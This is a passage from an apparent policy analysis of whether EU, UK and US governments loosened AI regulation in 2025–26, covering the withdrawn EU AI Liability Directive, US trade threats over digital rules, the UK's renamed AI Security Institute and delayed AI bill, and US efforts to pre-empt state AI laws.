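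Virkkunen later gave other reasons. She told the Financial Times that the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy, and denied that it had acted under pressure from the Trump administration, according to *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* (Gülen, 2025). In April she told Parliament's legal affairs committee that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, because each member state writes it into national law differently. She said she preferred regulations, which apply identically everywhere (Euronews, 2025). That argument supports replacing the proposal with a regulation, but it is a poor reason for leaving nothing in its place. Agence Europe titled its report *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism*. Hours before the hearing, she had presented a plan to relaunch the EU in the global AI race.

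The coincidence of dates is very weak evidence that Vance's speech caused the withdrawal. He spoke in the morning, and Bertuzzi published his report at 20:48 GMT the same day. The directive was one of 37 proposals that the Commission withdrew, according to Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025), and officials would not have compiled such a list in an afternoon. Politico had already reported that the programme would probably cut some long-debated digital proposals, including one on online privacy. Officials could have added the directive late, and Table.Media did call its withdrawal a surprise, but they would have had to react within hours to a speech aimed mainly at other laws. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* carried the view that the timing looked bad but that the decision was not a reaction to Vance.

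A more careful claim is that the Commission expected American hostility and wanted to remove an irritant before trade talks began. Verfassungsblog suggested that American opposition might have had some influence, but noted that the proposal's prospects had looked poor before the summit. Virkkunen's denial doesn't settle this, because she would have had reason to deny it either way. But the directive would have been an odd thing to offer. A concession can prevent a tariff only if the other side notices and values it, and the directive applied to European and American companies alike.

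Investment competition doesn't explain the decision well either, because, as with the AI Act, a developer selling in Europe could not have escaped the directive by moving. When Virkkunen spoke of competitiveness, she may have meant that European companies needed less paperwork to grow. If so, the Commission's new priorities, and perhaps lobbying, influenced the decision more than any particular rule abroad did.

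### The threats and their targets

After the Paris summit, the American government attached penalties to its complaints. The table lists the main steps in 2025 and the two sides' August trade agreement.

| Date | American action | Penalty or inducement | European rules concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Trump's memorandum on "overseas extortion" | Tariffs, and possible trade investigations | Digital taxes, fines, rules on online services and content |
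| 21 August | Joint Statement with the EU | A 15% ceiling on most tariffs | Network fees, duties on electronic transmissions, "unjustified digital trade barriers" |
| 25 August | Trump's post on social media | Further tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes, content rules and competition rules |
| November | Commerce Secretary Lutnick's visit to Brussels | Relief from 50% tariffs on steel and aluminium | Digital rules generally |
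| Mid-December | Trade Representative's post naming nine companies | Fees or restrictions on European service companies | Lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives affecting American service companies |
| 23 December | State Department visa bans | Exclusion from the United States | Regulation of online content |

None of these public actions named the AI Act as its target. In the February memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (White House, 2025), Trump was most specific about digital services taxes, which several countries charge on the revenue of large online platforms. He told the US Trade Representative to decide whether to renew Section 301 investigations into such taxes in France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the United States penalise foreign trade practices it judges unfair. Trump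 also ordered an inquiry into whether EU or British policies encouraged American companies to restrict speech.

His instructions were broad enough to cover AI law, though he did not mention it. Officials had to consider any foreign regulation that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation of United States companies". They also had to set up a process for American businesses to report foreign rules that harmed them, which an AI developer could have used to complain about the AI Act.

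The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) is the best evidence of what the EU conceded under pressure. The two sides had reached an outline trade deal in Scotland in July. They then argued over the statement's wording on digital rules, because the Americans wanted to keep open the possibility of concessions on the DSA, according to Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025). In the final text, the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. Both sides agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The only mention of AI is the EU's stated intention to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

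Elsewhere in the statement, the EU's promises on regulation are much more precise. It promised to propose changes to a law that holds companies responsible for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains, including its civil liability rules. It also promised more flexibility in its carbon border levy and said it would address American producers' concerns about its deforestation rules. The Americans got these commitments on named laws in writing, so if they had won a similar promise on the AI Act, they would probably have wanted that in writing too.

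Even these promises may not have resulted purely from coercion. The supply chain law had many critics in Europe as well as in America, and the EU had agreed to one relaxation of the carbon levy before the statement, so trade pressure may have helped European politicians do what they already wanted.

Trump reopened the dispute four days later. In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*, he threatened countries that kept digital taxes and similar rules with "substantial additional Tariffs" and restrictions on exports of American chips. He complained that such measures spared Chinese companies. Butler (2025) quotes him listing digital taxes, digital services legislation and digital markets regulations. The last two match the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest technology companies.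 AI entered into this threat only as leverage, since a country that can't buy advanced chips will struggle to build AI.

Canada had already given way to American pressure over its digital services tax. It scrapped the tax hours before it was due to take effect, to restart trade talks with Washington, according to DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure* (2025). The EU responded differently in August, when a Commission spokeswoman said that regulating economic activity on its own territory was the "sovereign right" of the EU and its members, as Bloomberg's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025) reported.

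The EU had the means to retaliate. Earlier in the year it had prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American exports, but negotiated instead. It also had the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets the Commission respond to economic pressure with tariffs, export controls and limits on access to the EU market. The analysts DW interviewed disagreed about whether to use it. One thought that going suddenly from no response to an untried and highly political tool would look inconsistent, while another thought the instrument would let the EU adjust its response to each threat.

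In November Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, offered a more explicit bargain. He told reporters in Brussels that Washington wanted the EU "to put these rules away" and find an approach that worked for America, and that the two sides could then deal with steel and aluminium (Euronews, 2025). Virkkunen responded by stressing the importance of the DMA and DSA.

In December the Trade Representative's office shifted its threats from countries to companies. It accused the EU of discriminating against American service providers and named nine European businesses with access to the American market: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify. TechInformed reported that the threat followed EU fines on X and Google. Mistral, a French AI developer, was listed because of its origin, not because of any complaint about AI rules. Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look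 Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) reported that officials were considering a Section 301 investigation and that the office had warned it would treat other countries with an "EU-style strategy" similarly. That warning suggests that Washington wanted to stop such rules from spreading as well as to change the EU's own.

A Euronews analysis (2025) of why the threat might fail argued that businesses and governments need to act before a law passes, because the DSA, DMA and AI Act had proved hard to cancel afterwards. By that reasoning, proposals such as the AI Liability Directive would be the easiest targets. But the Commission listed that proposal for withdrawal before Trump signed the February memorandum.

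The visa bans came a week after the trade threat. The State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner for technology, and four campaigners against disinformation. It said they had led efforts to "coerce American platforms" into censoring American views, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals for alleged online censorship*. The department relied on an immigration provision for people whose entry could seriously harm foreign policy. Macron called the bans "intimidation and coercion" (Fortune, 2025). The European Commission (2025) condemned them and again asserted its right to regulate. The bans were certainly meant to deter, but they concerned online speech.

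### Denials and what the EU did

The Commission denied throughout the year that it was trading away its digital rules. In its Q&A on the Joint Statement, quoted by PYMNTS, it said that the deal contained no commitment on EU digital regulations and that changes to the DMA and DSA "were not on the table". The claim that there was no commitment is slightly too strong, since the EU had promised in the same deal not to introduce network fees. But the EU had kept the DMA and DSA, the two laws the Americans most wanted to weaken.

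Weaker enforcement would have been a less visible concession. The European Commission's *Response to concern over US influence on DMA enforcement* (2025) records that European Digital Rights, a campaign group, wrote to the Commission that year about reports that DMA enforcement might be part of the trade talks. In April, the month Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA. The fines might have been larger in a calmer year, but they suggest that any restraint was incomplete.

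In March 2025 several members of the European Parliament complained about the third draft of the AI Act's code of practice, which tells developers of general-purpose models how to comply with the Act. They said the draft presented some mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary", including tests of whether a model could enable large-scale discrimination or spread disinformation. They feared that the Commission was trying to please the Trump administration, which had made clear it considered the Act anti-innovation and anti-American, according to Fortune (2025). American AI companies had also stepped up their lobbying against parts of the Act. A softer draft would have pleased both the companies and the White House, so the text alone can't show which of them, if either, influenced it.

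American coercion alone does not easily explain which EU laws the Commission proposed to loosen. American officials publicly attacked the DSA and DMA most often, and the Commission defended both. It proposed loosening the AI Act, which none of the public threats had named. The GDPR is a partial exception, since Vance had criticised it and the Commission proposed changes to privacy law in November.

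The Commission might have offered to weaken the AI Act to protect laws it valued more. Lutnick's visit to Brussels counts against this, because he came only days after the Commission had published its proposal on the Act and still made relief on steel depend on digital rules. But some in Brussels may have hoped the proposal would please Washington, even though it didn't satisfy him.

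## Britain's renamed AI institute and postponed AI bill

In 2025 Britain had no general AI law for Washington to attack, but it had an institute that tested advanced models with their developers' consent, and the governing party had promised to make such tests compulsory. The government renamed the institute in February 2025, and reports later that month said the government's AI bill would be delayed. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump Camp* (Jackson, 2025) presented both as signs that Britain was trying to keep the United States on its side. They need separate treatment because the bill would have given companies new duties, whereas the renaming did not change their existing ones.

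### A new name for the institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute's mandate was to test AI systems "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the government gave it £100 million, far more than its American and EU counterparts received.

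Labour won the July 2024 election, and its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said that "security" reflected the institute's focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If both were right, the institute had done little of the work that the government was ruling out.

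Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. He repeated the point about bias but added that other parts of his department were dealing with it, through a programme supporting ways to reduce discrimination by AI and through work on checking AI systems before organisations adopt them. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, "open or closed", which included models that anyone can download.

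His last point was missing from the press release. Citing an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Kyle warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. The US Commerce Department left that kind of risk out of its examples when it created CAISI in June. Kyle's emphasis seems to have varied with his audience. He talked about criminals and hostile states at a security conference attended by many foreign officials, and mentioned loss of control to an MP who worried about AI safety.

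He told Onwurah that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. Ritchie and colleagues suspected another motive, matching the language of American allies, though they thought the institute's basic objectives had not changed. They quote Kara Frederick, later a special assistant to Trump, calling the term "AI safety" "radioactive in some very conservative circles". Kyle's disclaimer about free speech supports their suspicion. Vance had complained in Paris that week about Europeans policing online content, while few people in Britain would have seen a threat to free speech in an institute that tests whether models can help make bioweapons.

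No company's legal duties changed. AISI had no statutory powers before or after February 2025, so developers gave it access to their models voluntarily. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee were still describing this arrangement in November 2026. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), they wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about the model's safety.

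AISI remained active after its change of name, which could have been a first step towards running it down. In October 2026 Narayan, the minister for AI, said it had more than a hundred technical staff (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). It also continued to publish findings that embarrassed developers. In late 2026 it reported that two OpenAI systems had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

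In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would keep working with AISI and hoped British agencies would use its assistant, Claude. The government announced no investment sum and no exemption from any rule, but ministers said they wanted more such agreements to raise productivity. The government was now courting the companies whose models it tested, which gave it a reason to avoid annoying them regardless of what other countries did.

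### The growth plan and the Paris declaration

Labour began courting technology companies before Trump's return. It came to power aiming for the fastest sustained growth in the G7. It had also promised not to raise taxes on working people and had limited its own borrowing, which, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, left it few conventional ways to pay for better public services. In October 2024, a month before the American election, it opened a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approvals for new technology, and said this would show that Britain was "open for business".

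The AI Opportunities Action Plan followed on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office. It was written by Matt Clifford, who had led the preparations for Sunak's summit, and the government accepted almost all of his 50 recommendations. He wanted more investment in computing infrastructure, more people trained to work with AI, and continued government support for AISI's tests. He also wanted sandboxes for robots, drones and driverless vehicles, in which companies could try out products under a regulator's supervision with less risk of liability. Starmer wrote in his introduction that Britain did not need to follow the American or the European path and would "test AI long before we regulate".

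That phrase made the promised bill sound less urgent, and Starmer wrote it before Trump had repealed anything. Domestic economic policy therefore explains some of Britain's caution. Competition for investment may also have played a part, because much of the growth Labour hoped for depended on foreign companies building data centres in Britain, and those companies could compare Britain with other places.

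A month later, Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. About 60 governments, including China's, signed it, as did the EU. A British spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. The United States also refused to sign but gave no reasons. The Law Gazette inferred from Vance's speech that the two countries had opposite reasons, with Britain finding the text too vague and the United States disliking cautious regulation.

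Others doubted the British explanation. A commentary from Queen Mary University of London, *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, reported a widespread view that the refusal was a U-turn for a party that had planned to regulate AI. It also reported that the media had linked the refusal and the bill's delay to a wider effort to stay close to Washington and avoid tariffs. The official reason is at least consistent with Kyle's emphasis on security in Munich three days later. But governments that find a declaration too weak often sign it and say so. The declaration did not bind companies, so the refusal is better evidence of Britain's diplomacy than of its approach to regulation. The EU, for example, signed the declaration, and the Commission dropped its AI liability proposal on the same day.

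### The promised bill and its delays

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". As the party's technology spokesman in opposition, Kyle had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" for declining to legislate. In November 2023 nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed to let governments test their most advanced models before release. The bill's main measure would have turned that agreement into a legal duty, so that developers could no longer refuse testing by AISI.

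Much else remained undecided, including what would happen if a model did badly. Some people wanted AISI to become the regulator. Others feared that companies would cooperate less with an institute that could punish them. Ritchie and colleagues thought this objection would be stronger if the Trump administration treated foreign regulation of American models as overreach. They favoured a flexible regulator that would set broad principles for safety, cybersecurity and transparency and let companies decide how to meet them. They suggested covering models whose training passed a threshold such as 10^26 operations, the general threshold in Biden's order.

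The commitment was weaker than the manifesto suggested. In July 2024 Labour used its first King's Speech, which lists the laws a government plans for the coming session of Parliament, to say it would "establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, but it did not fully commit to a bill that session. Observers nonetheless expected one before Christmas. Jackson reports that Kyle said in November he would bring in the law within the next year. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that the bill would not appear before the summer, to which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) added "if at all".

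Later in 2025 Kyle dropped the narrow bill in favour of a broad one that would also cover copyright. He planned to introduce it in the next parliamentary session, probably after May 2026, according to Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*. The new session began without the promised law, and Starmer's plans lapsed in his last months in office. Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced him as prime minister in July 2026.

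### Why ministers waited

The Guardian's report, based on three unnamed Labour sources, is the most direct evidence that foreign competition mattered. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* summarised it as saying that ministers hesitated to do anything that might discourage investment in AI, particularly by American companies. Jackson concluded from the same report that ministers were trying to please the Trump administration. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* also attributed the delay to fear of an American backlash.

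These accounts mix two motives, competition for investment and fear of coercion by Washington. The sources may have felt no need to separate them, since either would lead to the same delay. City AM, Lewis Silkin and Jackson all drew on the Guardian, so their agreement adds little to what the Guardian's three sources said. Anonymous sources can be franker than a press office, but they may also be trying to undermine a colleague's policy.

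Kyle's remarks give the report some support. In 2024 he said he was probably the first minister in his post to face companies "outspending our entire British state" on innovation, and that the government should show some humility and deal with them as it would with other states. He had promised to regulate these companies, and his remarks show that he was aware of their economic power before Trump took office, though he did not say he was delaying the bill because of it.

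Onwurah suspected American influence. Her committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the bill's absence was a response to criticism of Europe by Vance and Elon Musk. A spokesperson for Kyle's department told the Guardian that the government still intended to legislate, would hold a public consultation, and was refining its proposals so that they would "incentivise innovation and investment". Even by the department's own account, then, investment was one of the bill's aims, whereas the manifesto's concern had been safety.

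Copyright explains the later postponement better than the earlier one. Artists and the creative industries were angry about how AI developers use their work, and ministers responded by promising to settle the matter in the AI bill, which gave them a real reason to take longer. But this doesn't explain why the narrow bill had already slipped from its expected date of Christmas 2024 to the following summer at the earliest. If ministers had wanted compulsory testing quickly, they could have passed the short bill and dealt with copyright separately.

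Burnham's reorganisation of government after he took over would also have slowed any bill, but Starmer's plans had lapsed before it happened. Burnham split responsibility for technology across the government, as Ball (2026) described in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. He abolished Kyle's old department, and in September ministers admitted that parts of it had still not been reassigned, according to Koopman (2026) in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

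Burnham's ministers also had their own arguments against legislating. Narayan said at Labour's 2026 conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities and might escape human control, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a ban. Neither obstacle affects models trained in California and sold in Britain, which Labour had most reason to test.

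The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was more candid in December 2026, telling the BBC that if Britain legislated it might find it had "lost access to the frontier models", and that no single country could pass such a law. The Guardian reported that officials also feared a new regulator would make AISI lose its early access to American systems. Reynolds had been business secretary in early 2025 too, when the bill slipped, so his remarks may show how ministers were thinking then. But by late 2026 the models were far more capable and losing them would have hurt Britain more, so ministers may have developed this fear only after the bill was delayed.

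Reynolds was describing a danger that Ritchie and colleagues had called regulatory flight. Suppose a testing law costs a developer £100 million a year, however large the market. A developer that earns £500 million a year in the EU will pay to stay there. If it earns only £80 million in Britain, it will do better to withdraw. Identical rules can therefore be enforceable in the EU but not in Britain. These figures are invented, and the real cost of the British bill might have been small, because the main companies had already agreed to testing. But a company that accepts voluntary tests may still resist a law, because a law could delay a release or encourage other countries to pass their own. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, disagreed with Reynolds and said Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Neither could point to a test case, since Britain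 had never passed such a law.

### The Tech Prosperity Deal

If ministers delayed the bill to attract American money, they appeared to get it in September 2025, when Starmer and Trump signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Alongside it, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others announced £31 billion of investment in Britain, mostly in AI infrastructure, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026).

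The two governments also agreed to align policy on AI. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying that the United States was exporting its technology and "advancing pro-innovation policies worldwide". Sarah Cameron, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought Britain's challenge would be to attract investment without compromising the approach to AI regulation it had committed to.

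The link between the investment and the bill is weak, however. Most of the money was for data centres, and a duty to let AISI test new models would not have made them more expensive to build or run. Selling a model in Britain would obviously call for a British test, but training one there for sale abroad might not. The companies may have liked the government's friendliness, but land, electricity and planning permission affected their costs more directly.

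By December 2025 the deal had stalled over British restrictions on American farm products, Britain's 2% digital services tax, and the Online Safety Act, which regulates harmful content on online platforms. Talks resumed in February 2026, but the disputes over the tax and online safety remained unresolved, and within a year companies had abandoned some of their pledges.

In August 2026 the Trump administration threatened 100% tariffs over digital taxes and said this was "not a bluff" (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss Britain's digital services tax. Kirkwood notes that Starmer's government had almost cut the tax in exchange for lower tariffs but kept it.

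As in Brussels, American officials attacked laws on taxes and online content, and the government defended those laws while it loosened its plans for AI. Ministers might have given up the AI bill because it was the easiest concession to make. No draft had been published, and the bill, unlike the tax, raised no revenue. If so, Britain gained little, because Washington let the deal stall over the other disputes anyway.

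### The renaming under the five tests

The renaming came 25 days after Trump revoked Biden's order, so Kyle could have been responding to the change in Washington, though he couldn't have been copying the name CAISI, which Lutnick announced almost four months later. Kyle's letter and press release mention no foreign rule and no investment that Britain might lose, and only the line about free speech suggests an American audience. The test of whether a rule falls on mobile activity doesn't apply here, because AISI imposed no rules that a company could escape by leaving Britain.

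After the renaming, AISI kept testing models and publishing uncomfortable results, which is also evidence against a race to regulate less. Comparing the two governments gives the idea of a race more support, because Labour's election explains the British renaming less well than Trump's election explains the American one. Labour had been in office for seven months when it changed the name, and it had promised stricter rules for AI developers than the Conservatives had. Most likely, Kyle wanted a name that would appeal to Washington and to a public worried about crime, and he could have it without giving up any of the institute's main work.

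### The bill under the five tests

Labour had already avoided a firm commitment to the bill in July 2024, four months before the American election. The bill was then expected by Christmas and missed that date while Biden was still president, though ministers knew by then that Trump had won and had promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Trump's victory may have contributed to that delay, and his first weeks in office more probably contributed to the further delay until summer. But Britain was not matching an American repeal, because its bill would have gone further than American policy under either president. Biden had made companies report their own test results but never required them to submit models to a government tester.

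The documents only partly support the idea that Britain was competing to regulate less. The Guardian's sources cited a fear of losing American investment, and Reynolds later cited a fear of losing American AI models. No published assessment estimates either loss or names a company that had threatened to leave.

Compulsory testing would have been a rule on products, like much of the AI Act, so Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could not have escaped it by moving to California. Competition for offices and data centres is therefore a poor explanation for the bill's delay, unless investors would have taken the bill as a sign of stricter rules to come. Companies could more plausibly threaten to withhold a model, and that threat works better against Britain than against the EU. Strategic rivalry explains little, because Reynolds himself described the race as mainly between the United States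 and China, and Britain was not trying to overtake either.

After the first delay, ministers under two prime ministers kept finding reasons to postpone the AI bill. But in October 2026 the government proposed powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, through an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. A government simply following the United States towards lighter rules would not have sought these powers.

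The comparison between governments most strongly supports outside influence, because the same party, and in Kyle's case the same minister, promised the bill and then postponed it. But Labour's need for growth had not changed either, and that alone might have led it to give the bill lower priority. Britain fits the definition of a race to the bottom only if ministers would have preferred binding rules had other countries adopted them. The manifesto suggests that they would have in 2024. Reynolds's remark that no country could act alone also suggests this, but he called compulsory testing before release counter-productive, which sounds like an objection to the rule itself. Burnham has promised a global code on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and his government should want that code to be binding if fear of acting alone held it back.

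## The US AI Action Plan and the campaign against state AI laws

After Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, the federal government had little AI policy left to loosen, but the states were still making rules. Republicans in Congress tried to suspend state AI laws for ten years, the White House recommended withholding money from states with burdensome ones, and in December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge them. All three were attempts at pre-emption, in which federal law or action displaces state law. Whether they were part of a race to regulate less depends on whether the supposed race was among the states or between the United States and China.

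### What the Action Plan recommended

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had requested in January. Three of his advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios (science), David Sacks (AI) and Marco Rubio (national security). The plan has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025) counts over 90 federal actions in it.

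The plan lists every action under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, described the goals as nonbinding. The plan's release did not change any company's legal duties. Agencies had to carry it out with existing powers, or Trump had to sign further orders, as he did that month to speed up permits for data centres.

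Several recommendations were plainly deregulatory. The White House science office would ask businesses and the public which federal rules hindered AI, and the budget office would work with agencies to revise or repeal those rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would review investigations begun under Biden and drop legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It would also try to change or cancel past settlements that imposed such a burden. The FTC changes could have weakened enforcement without changing the law.

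The White House recommended that federal agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds, and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, would examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. But the White House wrote that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. It did not define "prudent", so an agency could have read the passage as allowing it to limit funding for almost any state or almost none.

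Other recommendations gave the government more to do. CAISI would continue testing American and foreign models for security risks. The White House conceded that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on controlling AI systems. It also wanted the government to prepare for AI failures that disrupt critical services.

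The strictest proposals concerned biology and computer chips. The White House wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, and to enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises. It also recommended new export controls on components of chip-making machines, and suggested using location checks to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". These proposals do not fit a general wish to regulate less. The administration was willing to impose duties where it saw a danger from terrorists or foreign rivals, but it left the testing of American models voluntary.

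### What China had to do with it

The plan's full title begins *Winning the Race*, and *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) described its aim as American supremacy "in the race with China". In the chapter on red tape, the White House argued that American companies must be free of bureaucracy if the country is to keep its lead, but it didn't mention China or give an example of a rival that had gained from lighter rules.

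The Action Plan admitted that rivals were ahead only in electricity and data. It said that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly expanded its grid, and that other countries had collected far more scientific data. The comparison with China is therefore a much better argument for building power stations, and perhaps for cutting the environmental reviews that delay them, than for abolishing rules on AI models.

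The White House did not name any Chinese, European or British AI rule that America should match. It treated foreign rules as something to resist, complaining that too many proposals from bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7 had favoured "burdensome regulations" and telling American diplomats to argue for approaches that promote innovation. As in Vance's Paris speech, the aim was to get other countries to loosen their rules, not to draw investment away from those countries.

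The White House did worry that other countries would undercut its export controls. If the United States stops its companies from selling a chip-making component to China and an allied country sells one instead, the American company loses the sale and China gets the component anyway. The White House kept its controls and wanted allies to adopt the same ones. If they refused, it proposed using secondary tariffs and a rule that extends American export law to some foreign-made goods.

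Companies had made their requests in March 2025, when the government invited submissions for the plan. OpenAI proposed that developers voluntarily share their models with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. It warned that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was closing the gap with American companies. It also wanted to protect developers' ability to train on copyrighted works. Google also asked the federal government to pre-empt state AI laws. Anthropic put more weight on government testing, export controls and energy, and warned that developers might move abroad over electricity.

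OpenAI got only part of what it wanted. The White House recommended voluntary testing, but it offered pressure on states through their funding instead of full pre-emption, and it left copyright out of the plan. OpenAI's submission is good evidence that large developers wanted to be rid of state laws, but weaker evidence that competition with China was the reason, because a company facing dozens of different state laws would ask for relief even if it had no foreign competitors.

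### From the moratorium to Order 14365

Congress considered pre-empting state AI laws before the Action Plan appeared. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to deny federal broadband money to states with laws that restricted AI companies, according to a news article reposted on longform.social. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and the budget became law in July without it.

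The vote count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once his side had lost. Still, appeals to the race with China had not persuaded enough Republicans to override their own states. Supporters tried again that autumn to pass pre-emption, this time through the annual defence bill. A draft executive order against state laws leaked in November, and the lobbying firm MultiState (2025) suspected that the White House meant it as leverage in that effort. The attempt failed, and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The law firm Goodwin (2025) said the order used indirect methods because Congress had not given Trump direct ones.

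In the order published in the Federal Register (2025), Trump wrote that America was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that excessive state regulation threatened its chances of winning. He complained that 50 different sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some states force developers to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate activity beyond their borders. The only state law he named was Colorado's, which banned algorithmic discrimination. Fortune (2026) reported that critics in both parties feared the order would benefit AI giants that already faced little oversight.

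The order did not itself cancel any state law, as the law firm Baker Botts pointed out in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. That would require an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Trump instead assigned tasks to agencies, which had made limited progress by late 2026.

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | The Attorney General created it on 9 January |
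| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March | Commerce had still not published it on 24 April |
| Commerce notice denying some broadband funds to listed states | 11 March | "No final decision" by 30 June; a September notice on the same funds left other uses for later |
| FTC statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws | 11 March | The FTC published a proposal in July |
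| FCC inquiry into a national reporting standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | The 90 days had not begun by 24 April |
| Proposal for a federal law | None | The White House published four pages in March |

The Attorney General's memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats Trump's argument about 50 regulatory regimes. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, expected the task force to argue that state laws conflicted with existing federal regulations or unconstitutionally interfered with trade between states. But when the department first tried to get a state AI law struck down, by joining xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April, it relied on a different argument, about racial and sexual equality. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not say, when asked, whether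 the case was part of the task force's work.

The FTC proposed that a company acts deceptively if it steers its AI system's answers towards an undisclosed goal, ideological or otherwise, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). A state law that required such steering would then conflict with federal law and give way to it. The FTC (2026) cited Colorado's law as an example, apparently meaning the 2024 version, which Colorado had replaced two months earlier. The public could comment until the end of July. Even a final statement would only give the agency's reading of the law, which a court could reject.

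The broadband condition was the most direct threat to states. Congress had created a $42 billion programme to connect homes and businesses, and about $20 billion remained after the states planned their networks. Trump wanted to deny that remainder to any state on the Commerce list. In June 2026 Arielle Roth, who ran the programme, told Congress she had made no final decision, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Doris Matsui, a Democrat from California, objected that Congress had never made the money depend on a state's AI laws.

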